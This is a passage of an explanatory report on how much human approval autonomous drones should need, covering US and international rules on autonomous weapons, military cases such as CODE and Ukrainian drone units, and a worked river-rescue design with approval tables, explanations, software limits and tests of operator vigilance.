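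The memorandum offers some hints about the new rules. It aims to speed up military use of AI and remove barriers to it, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A system whose operator can only watch and intervene would meet that definition, so the requirement fits a veto, or even an override after the fact, at least as well as consent. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules may not be public.

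A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if a rapid revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. Others think the existing version is too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its weapon reviews transparent and limit waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

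### Precautions and the treaty talks

The directive also requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. The most relevant part is the duty of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

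Article 57 does not mention consent or veto. Before take-off, a commander could satisfy the duty to verify if good intelligence showed that an area held only military vehicles and would probably stay that way. The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet in advance. If two loggers climb out of a targeted truck and nobody is watching, it never becomes apparent to anyone that the attack should stop.

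Lawyers can disagree about whether the commander broke a rule. On a narrow reading, the commander did not, because nobody knew about the loggers. On a broader reading, a commander who could have kept someone watching but chose not to failed to take a feasible precaution. The broader reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, since otherwise an armed force could reduce its duties by arranging to know less. But it requires only that someone be able to watch and stop the attack, which a veto with a working link would allow.

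In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross said states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

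This position is stricter than the US directive, but it also does not require consent for each strike. An autonomous weapon could still destroy an unoccupied radar on a mountain top within agreed limits. The launcher is a harder case because, although it is a military object, it has a crew, and the software may have mistaken a logging truck with people in the cab for a launcher. A rule that allows attacks on objects and forbids attacks on people does not resolve the case of an object with people inside, which makes the limits on where and in what situations the weapon may be used especially important.

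Many governments also want new law. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to further consultations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and regulates others, an approach many states also favour. The *New Agenda for Peace*, the UN Secretary-General's 2023 policy brief, set 2026 as the target date for a binding agreement.

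International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. States agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiaries. According to Just Security, a group of government experts was still discussing a draft text in 2025, including the basic definitions. The group works by consensus, so a few opponents can delay an agreement. Its mandate called for a report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

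### Which approvals people kept

Armed forces and companies have meanwhile made their own choices about operator approval. Public accounts often give the number of drones one person controls but are vague about the approvals required, which are a separate matter.

#### A Tornado pilot with four drones

*QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) describes trial flights over south-west England in which the pilot of a Tornado fast jet also commanded four unmanned aircraft. One was a converted airliner standing in for a drone, with a crew on board for safety and for take-off and landing. The other three were simulated.

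In a simulated attack on a moving target, the drones organized themselves, communicated with each other, sensed their surroundings and aimed their weapons, while the pilot kept the final decision to fire. In the terms used earlier, the pilot approved the search and coordination in advance, but firing required consent.

The trial established that a fast-jet pilot could direct such a group from the cockpit, but not that the pilot could judge each target well. The weapons were simulated, the published account describes no case in which the drones proposed a wrong target, and a pilot flying low or under fire would have had much less attention to spare.

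#### DARPA's CODE programme

The British drones needed a working link to the Tornado. DARPA tried to reduce that dependence with its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA reported in 2018 and 2019, a human commander gave a team of aircraft its objectives. The aircraft then shared information, divided up the work, and dealt with both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission.

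The commander supervised the aircraft while the link worked. When jamming weakened or cut the link, the aircraft continued with their existing objectives without live direction, so the commander's approval of the mission had to cover events that had not happened yet. Such advance approval is ordinary for a search. If the plan also allowed attacks and a target appeared after the link failed, a human would have approved the kind of target, but the software would have chosen the individual one.

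#### Practice that is stricter than the technology

Users may give a drone less autonomy than it is capable of. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drones therefore wait for consent, although they could act unless an operator vetoed them. A change of policy or a software setting could presumably remove that restriction quickly, which is one reason to ask about the approval rule as well as the hardware.

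In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight and recognize targets even after losing the signal. Operators gave their approval late enough to see the aircraft they were targeting, and the software was needed only to finish the attack.

#### Ukraine in 2026

Most Ukrainian strikes still involve several people. CSIS describes a typical team as a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander. That makes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target. Software that recognizes targets and helps with navigation is already routine, but the commander still decides whether to engage.

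Ukraine is short of soldiers and wants to use fewer of them per drone. In August, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, was putting a whole raid of five bombers under a single operator. This arrangement could require a separate approval for each release, or one approval for the whole raid, with the aircraft working through a list of targets that people chose beforehand. A human chooses the targets in both cases, but only separate approvals let the pilot spare a target after seeing something unexpected there.

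Smaller crews also weaken the check, even when the approval rule stays the same. Under the older arrangement, a pilot or sensor operator might notice children near the target and tell the commander before the attack. If software takes over their jobs, the commander still approves every strike but hears from fewer people who have looked at the picture.

#### A Swedish drone and a human-drawn map

In September 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and successfully bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn. This division of decisions between human and drone resembles the Ukrainian kill boxes described earlier.

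The more a person knows about what is inside the area they draw on the map, the more judgment they exercise over the target. Drawing a boundary around a fenced firing range with one vehicle in it comes close to selecting the target, while drawing one around a valley with a road and a sawmill mostly leaves the choice to the software. In both cases the drone would have "picked a target inside a human-drawn area", so readers cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the approval was careful.

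#### The Pentagon's fleet software

The Pentagon's $100 million competition for fleet software is part of a programme called Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. In the November announcement republished by Newsroom America, the department said the software would help operators task, manage and understand many kinds of unmanned vehicles, and a Navy SEAL working on the effort said it puts the operator "at the center". The department did not specify who would approve the release of a weapon.

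When DIU launched the competition, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. He wanted commanders to give orders in plain language. These orders approve actions in advance, and their limits are only as clear as their wording. If a commander tells the fleet to "stop any launchers reaching the river", the software has to work out whether "stop" includes bombing them. Understanding what the fleet is doing would help the commander notice a wrong interpretation, but the commander can prevent the resulting attack only if it waits for an answer or there is time to veto it.

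### Can a person approve every strike?

One argument against requiring consent for every strike is that the radio link can fail. CSIS calls the link a tether, because most current drones need a human operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and fail when an enemy jams the signal or a hill blocks it. An enemy can therefore protect targets by jamming if every attack needs consent. Removing a jammed drone's permissions has a similar effect. The problem grows with the number of drones, since hundreds could find targets faster than their operators could look at them.

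Another argument is based on competition with Russia. CSIS warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. That warning is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement in the same analysis that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as an autonomous munition, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, but it is unclear how often it does so or how often it is wrong.

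Autonomous attack, as the Pentagon defines it, predates this competition. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy could find and attack enemy radars by itself. A radar gives off a distinctive signal and is seldom mistaken for a truck, so the Harpy's history supports advance approval for attacks on radars much better than for attacks on trucks under trees.

#### How old is the approval?

Opponents of approving attacks long in advance reply that a person who agreed to an attack an hour ago has made no judgment about what is in front of the drone now. Just Security illustrates this with a brigade that sends a swarm against a specific tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander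 would be responsible if they attacked unlawfully.

Such an approval quickly goes out of date. At 20 km/h, a tank can travel nearly 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After 30 seconds, the circle covers less than a tenth of a square kilometre. The area grows with the square of the time, so an approval 40 times as old leaves 1,600 times as much ground where the drone might find the wrong vehicle.

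Armies have long attacked targets that nobody could see at the moment of impact, and supporters of advance approval can cite this as precedent. A commander who orders artillery fire at a crossroads relies on old information, as does one who approves a drone strike in advance. But the artillery commander knows where the shell is meant to land and can consider who might be there, whereas a searching drone goes wherever its software detects something that looks like a tank.

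#### Jamming and speed are different problems

A force can still require consent when jamming is a risk, because a drone that loses its link can hold its fire. The force may then lose the target, but the possible loss of an empty supply truck is little reason to let the drone attack without approval.

The operators in Operation Spiderweb avoided much of the problem by choosing their targets before the drones had to act without a signal. If jamming begins only in the last part of an attack, an operator can see the actual target and approve the strike seconds or minutes before the drone completes it alone. This works well against parked aircraft but less well against a moving truck, because the drone may confuse it with a similar truck passing by. It fails if jamming covers the whole area, because the operator never sees the target.

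Speed is a better argument against reviewing each target individually when the targets are weapons in flight. If ten missiles are thirty seconds from a base, an operator doesn't have time to review them one at a time. The directive's exemptions for local defence apply to such situations but still require an operator to supervise. Searching for a launcher, by contrast, takes minutes or hours. The operator may have to decide quickly at the end, but much of the pressure comes from supervising too many drones at once, which a commander can change.

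The Kabul strike is a problem both for defenders of per-strike consent and for those who prefer to trust the software. Humans watched for eight hours, approved the attack and killed ten civilians. Better aim would not have helped, because they had misidentified the target, and software trained to recognize suspicious behaviour might well have made the same mistake. Instead of another approval from someone who already believed the driver was guilty, it might have helped more to have someone who had not followed the car all day argue that he was innocent.

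## Writing approval rules for a whole mission

An armed drone can usually hold its fire as a safe default when the operator does not answer, but a rescue drone has no safe default because someone may drown while it waits. Suppose a kayaker is missing on a flooded river. Six drones search a six-kilometre stretch, and one of them also carries a flotation aid. One operator supervises the drones, an incident commander runs the rescue, and a boat crew stands by. Onlookers have gathered on a footbridge halfway along the stretch.

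Researchers at the University of Notre Dame worked through a similar mission with firefighters from South Bend, Indiana, while developing a drone system called DroneResponse. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a drone that detects a likely victim, starts tracking and sends video so a person can confirm the sighting. It also includes 17 questions for designers to settle with the crews who will use the drones.

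### Questions for the crew

The questions that bear most directly on approval come down to four:

- Where do the drones decide alone? Over the river, they could choose their own search legs and start following a sighting.
- What limits apply? Limits may come from safety, ethics, regulations or the crew's distrust of the software. The footbridge is an obvious case.
- Who may raise or lower a drone's autonomy, and how? The operator might remove any permission at once, while only the incident commander could allow flights over the crowd.
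- When do people need an explanation, and what should it contain? If a drone leaves its search area, the operator should at least see what it has detected.

The "how" in the third question matters because different ways of lowering a drone's autonomy affect the operator differently. Agrawal and colleagues mention several, including a higher confidence threshold for tracking and a requirement to get permission first. If brown floodwater is confusing the recognition software, a higher threshold means the operator sees fewer false sightings, but a real person who scores just below it never appears on the screen. If tracking needs permission instead, the operator still sees every sighting but has to answer more requests.

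Designers also need to think through overrides. In one of their examples, a drone that is tracking a victim runs low on battery, and the other drones choose a replacement among themselves. If the operator prefers a different drone, the system has to give that drone the job and stop the search for a replacement. If the designer forgets the second step, two drones could go to the same place, leaving two stretches of river unwatched.

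Agrawal and colleagues based the questions on five kinds of mission, then tried them on a sixth, a building fire, using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters. They had not yet built the resulting rules into their working system. The questions are a sensible checklist, but the work does not establish that crews who use them end up with better rules.

A designer can also list how each exchange between person and machine might fail. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) do this for an imaginary air traffic control assistant in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. The assistant's recommended landing order might keep changing or take too long to understand. Controllers might then ignore the assistant or accept advice they have not understood. Over the river, a sighting whose position keeps jumping on the map could have the same effects.

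### The river-search table

Here is one possible set of rules. The times and distances are invented, and a real crew would adjust them.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Time to answer | Approval level | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a search leg | A few wasted minutes | Yes | None needed | Acts alone | The drone flies the leg |
| Descend to 15 metres over water | The drone hits a branch or cable | The descent, yes; a crash, no | None needed | Acts alone, within hard limits | The drone descends |
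| Follow a possible sighting | Part of the river goes unwatched | Yes, if someone notices | 2 minutes to confirm the sighting | Acts, then reports | The drone keeps following and another covers its stretch |
| Drop the aid to a person the operator has confirmed | The aid misses or hits the person | No | 20 seconds after the drone arrives | Veto | The drone drops the aid |
| Drop the aid at an unconfirmed sighting | The only aid lands beside a log | No | As long as the sighting is in view | Consent | The drone waits nearby with the aid |
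| Fly over the crowd | A falling drone injures someone | No | 30 seconds, then the request lapses | Consent | The drone goes round |
| Stay with a sighting on a low battery | The drone falls into the river or onto someone | Only while it can still get home | 1 minute | Consent | The drone calls a replacement and returns |
| Mark a stretch as searched | Nobody looks there again | Yes, but perhaps too late | No limit | Consent | The stretch stays on the search list |

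A drone follows a sighting before the operator approves it because the river could carry the person out of view. At two metres a second, a person drifts 120 metres in a minute, so a drone that waited for an answer might lose them. But each false sighting takes a sixth of the fleet away from the search. A sensible limit would let two drones follow sightings at the same time without approval and require consent for a third.

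The rule for the drop was the hardest to set. Agrawal and colleagues list information a human might have that the drone does not: when the boat will actually arrive, whether the victim is conscious, whether branches are in the way, and whether the victim is already safe on a rock. The operator needs time to consider this. The drop is the only irreversible step and the only one that needs a decision, so the drone can set off at once and the operator can decide meanwhile. If the drone is 600 metres away and flies at 15 metres a second, the operator has 40 seconds to look at the video before it arrives.

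Suppose the aid raises a struggling kayaker's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Dropping it beside a log lowers the real kayaker's chance by 15 points on average, because the drones may find him later with nothing left to drop. The drones should then drop the aid if the chance that they have sighted the kayaker is more than one in three. The chance should be well above that if the operator has confirmed the sighting, but may not be if only the software has reported it. This is why, if the operator doesn't respond, the drones drop the aid at a confirmed sighting but wait at an unconfirmed one. The screen would have to show very clearly which rule applies, because confusing the two would be a mode error.

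The best default for a low battery depends on the mission. In a man-overboard scenario that the Notre Dame group discussed with the US Navy, a drone that had found a victim with no other help nearby would land in the water when its battery ran out and float there as a beacon, instead of flying home. In the river mission, the drone can't float and five others can take over, so returning makes more sense.

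Marking a stretch as searched may be the most dangerous item in the table, even though it looks like paperwork. If the kayaker is under a tree root and the software has missed him, no sighting will prompt a request for approval. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, warns that people who are hard to detect can drop out of the operational picture. Requiring consent before a stretch is marked as searched gives the operator a chance to have the drones look again where the bank is overgrown.

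### What an explanation should show

The operator can only confirm a sighting if the drone's explanation helps them judge it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people five recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. On-screen explanations described what a drone had detected and how it was responding, such as by flying lower and slower because of mist. Seventy-eight crowd workers watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In three of the recordings, a drone had misread the scene.

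In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. The crowd workers who saw this recording described only 23 per cent of the mission's status correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist.

About 81 per cent of the crowd workers who saw the false person checked the drone's video or said they wanted to. Their main complaint was trouble recognizing objects in it. For a river search, a larger picture and a few still frames would probably help more than a reminder to be careful.

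When two drones reported events at the same time, 64 per cent of crowd workers understood both events with brief explanations and 48 per cent with detailed ones. Each recording had an average of about 16 crowd workers, so the gap may reflect only a few people's answers. It does fit their comments, many of which were complaints that things happened too fast.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study shows that explanations failed to prevent automation bias, even among experts. They conclude that explanations made the bias worse, but the study can't establish this because every participant received some explanation.

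They recommend limiting an explanation to about four pieces of information and prioritizing uncertain or consequential actions. Their interface saved the operator's attention by leaving out the details when a drone was confident, but in one recording a drone was confident and wrong about mist, and only two of the seven experts noticed. It seems safer to choose what to explain based on an action's consequences than on the drone's confidence. For example, before every drop, the operator could see the clearest frames, the position, the boat's expected arrival and the time left to answer, however confident the software was.

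### Three ways to set the levels

The table gives each action its own approval level. A designer could instead use one level for everything, or have software compute the levels during the flight. To compare these three approaches, suppose an hour of searching produces 90 search legs, 30 descents, 12 possible sightings, 2 proposed drops, 4 routes over the crowd, 6 low-battery requests and 12 stretches to mark as searched, and that each review takes 20 seconds.

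| Design | Attention | Predictability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for everything | 156 requests, or 52 minutes of reviews | One rule to remember | No action without approval, but a drop may wait behind search legs |
| Fixed table by action | 36 requests, or 12 minutes | Several rules, which stay the same | Protects against the worst errors, but ignores changes such as fog |
| Levels computed in flight | Rises and falls with conditions | The same action may need consent at two o'clock and not at three | Can respond to fog, but only if the software measures the risk correctly |

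Requiring the operator's consent for every action is easy to explain and would work with one drone. With six, the operator is busy for 87 per cent of the hour, which is close to the load at which requests wait a very long time. The queue would be shorter if every action went ahead unless the operator vetoed it during a countdown, but a drone would then fly over the footbridge if the operator missed the countdown. A designer who uses one approval level for the whole mission has to accept either long waits or the risk of such a flight.

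The fixed table leaves the operator free for 48 minutes to talk to the boat crew and direct the search. According to *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, emergency crews want autonomy that is easy to learn and fits their local protocols. A fixed table suits them because they can print it and practise with it. Its weakness is that it was written before the fog came down, so its rules may not suit the new conditions.

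Computed levels address that weakness, and some robot teams already adjust autonomy during a mission. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes robots that work alone whenever possible and move to lower levels of autonomy when they need help. For some measurements, a robot suspends its mission while it waits for the operator. A drone searching the river would leave water unwatched if it stopped every time it asked a question, so a designer who borrows the idea should pause only the action that needs the operator's input.

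*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation that tested part of this approach. Ten pilots each supervised four drones over a wildfire, with and without an assistant that showed a mission-risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a play once the score reached 50. When one drone's battery began to drain too fast, only two of the ten pilots acted without the assistant, and all ten acted with it. When the weather worsened, five acted without it and all ten with it.

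That is strong evidence for alerts based on risk but weak evidence for computed approval levels, because the researchers scripted the changes in the score and the pilots made every decision themselves, regardless of the score. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended plays, but the paper describes no wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected a bad one. Only half of the pilots previewed a play before carrying it out. The assistant made no significant difference to workload, situational awareness or trust.

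Computed levels also make the operator's job harder to learn. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which frequent changes in autonomy reduced operators' awareness and forced them to keep reassessing what the drones were doing. Longo adds that operators may not know why a level has changed, particularly if the system is reacting to their heart rate or eye movements.

For the river search, the best choice is probably a fixed table with a second one ready for poor visibility. In fog, the second table might let only one drone follow sightings without consent, and require two passes before the software could propose marking a stretch as searched. The software could recommend the switch, and the operator would make it once for all six drones. The operator might switch too late, but would know which rules applied. This judgment rests on the workload figures and the earlier evidence about mode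 errors, because none of these studies compared the three designs directly.

### Limits that software enforces

The drones can descend without approval only if another safeguard keeps them out of the trees. This can be a hard limit, a rule in the software that blocks an unsafe action whether the order comes from the planning software, the operator or the incident commander.

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* describes how this could work for an operator's own commands. Suppose the operator says "go right" to get a better view of the bank. The software estimates how likely it is that it interpreted the command correctly. It then plans a short movement and checks it against the terrain, the paths of nearby drones, limits on speed and distance, and the quality of its data. If the full movement is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or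 rejects it if no safe version exists. It keeps checking during the movement and makes the drone hover if it is about to break a limit.

In the paper's example settings, a sideways command moves the drone at most one metre, and the drone must stay within five metres of an anchor point. Because the anchor moves with each new command, twenty commands to go right could take the drone 20 metres, perhaps over the footbridge. The five-metre limit prevents a sudden lurch, but protecting the crowd requires a separate boundary on the map.

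The researchers have tested the model only in a laboratory prototype with a simple simulated drone, where it stopped or limited unsafe movements when they introduced obstacles. It does not yet account for wind, drift in satellite positioning or radio delays, all of which are likely over a flooded river.

*GURU* shows why it matters whether a rule sets a hard limit or only a penalty. Its rules reject a plan for a team of aircraft if too few aircraft are active or the radio links are too weak, and they impose a fallback if no permitted plan remains. But in the prototype, a close approach between aircraft only adds a penalty to the plan's score, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. In one comparison, further training raised the share of successful simulated missions from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The paper acknowledges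 that separation should become a hard limit with an independent check.

Such checks can replace approvals that people would handle badly. Software can compare a drone's path with a terrain map many times a second, which is impossible for an operator glancing at six video feeds. In the river search, these checks remove 30 descents from the queue.

The software's checks can't replace the operator's judgment about what the drones have found. If a drone mistakes a log for a person, it could drop the only flotation aid there without breaking any limit on height, speed or separation. The checks also depend on their data, so if the map leaves out a cable across the river, the software may approve a path through it.

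A hard limit can also block the right action. People swept down a river often end up tangled in tree roots near the bank, and a rule that keeps drones five metres from branches could stop aid from reaching them. An override would solve this, but it would let a stressed operator fly a drone into the person they were trying to save. It seems better to settle the distance before the mission and then keep to it. If the software blocks a command, it should immediately display the reason so that the operator can send the boat instead. It also needs a safe alternative, because a drone that hovers after every blocked command will eventually run out of battery.

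Some restrictions should be less rigid than hard limits such as the minimum distance between drones. The incident commander may have good reason to allow one flight over the footbridge, for instance if the kayaker is drifting beneath it, so the restriction on flying there belongs in the approval table.

### Testing whether approval works

Longo argues that whether an operator at the screen is really in control depends on what they can see, how the screen shows uncertainty, whether they can challenge and override the system, and how their organization judges their decisions afterwards. Longo's report reviews other people's research and does not measure how much each condition matters, but designers can check their systems against the list. For example, an operator who has two seconds and a blurred image cannot meaningfully approve a drop, even with a button to stop it.

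Records can hide this problem. Longo points out that a log may show that an operator approved something without showing how uncertain it was or what the operator could have known. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person nearest the system. The river-search log should therefore include, for each request, the images on the screen, the software's stated confidence, the time left and the number of other requests waiting.

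A crew can use those records to test its approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for AI agents in banks, where a careless approval might release a payment. The tests would measure how long people take to answer and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If people approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the system as one that acts without approval for each action, whatever its settings. The paper is a working draft, but the same reasoning applies to drones.

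Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a one-second answer may come from an expert looking at a clear picture or from someone who has stopped looking. Comparing easy and difficult cases helps. If operators spend no longer on a dark shape under branches than on a person waving from a rock, they are probably not examining either.

The operator's rejection rate has to be compared with the software's error rate. Suppose the boat crew finds that 40 per cent of the software's sightings were logs or rubbish. An operator who rejected only 5 per cent of all sightings let most of the errors through. If nearly all the sightings were real, rejecting 5 per cent might be too many.

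The planted-error exercises suggested earlier give the most direct answer. The ground station has to keep each wrong proposal, such as a log labelled as a person, from reaching a drone even if the operator approves it. The crew should also include correct proposals that are hard to judge, since an operator could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

A few tests are not enough to measure an operator's catch rate. If an operator catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent. An operator who catches 20 out of 20 might still miss as many as one in seven. The crew also needs to test when the operator is busy, because a catch rate from a quiet afternoon is a poor guide to how the operator will perform when two sightings and a low-battery warning arrive together.

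If the results are poor, the remedy depends on the action. For a flight over the crowd, the crew could withdraw the option until operators do better. For a confirmed drop, they could improve the picture or have a second person judge the sighting independently. They should also repeat the tests after every update to the recognition software, because the new version may make mistakes that operators haven't learned to catch.
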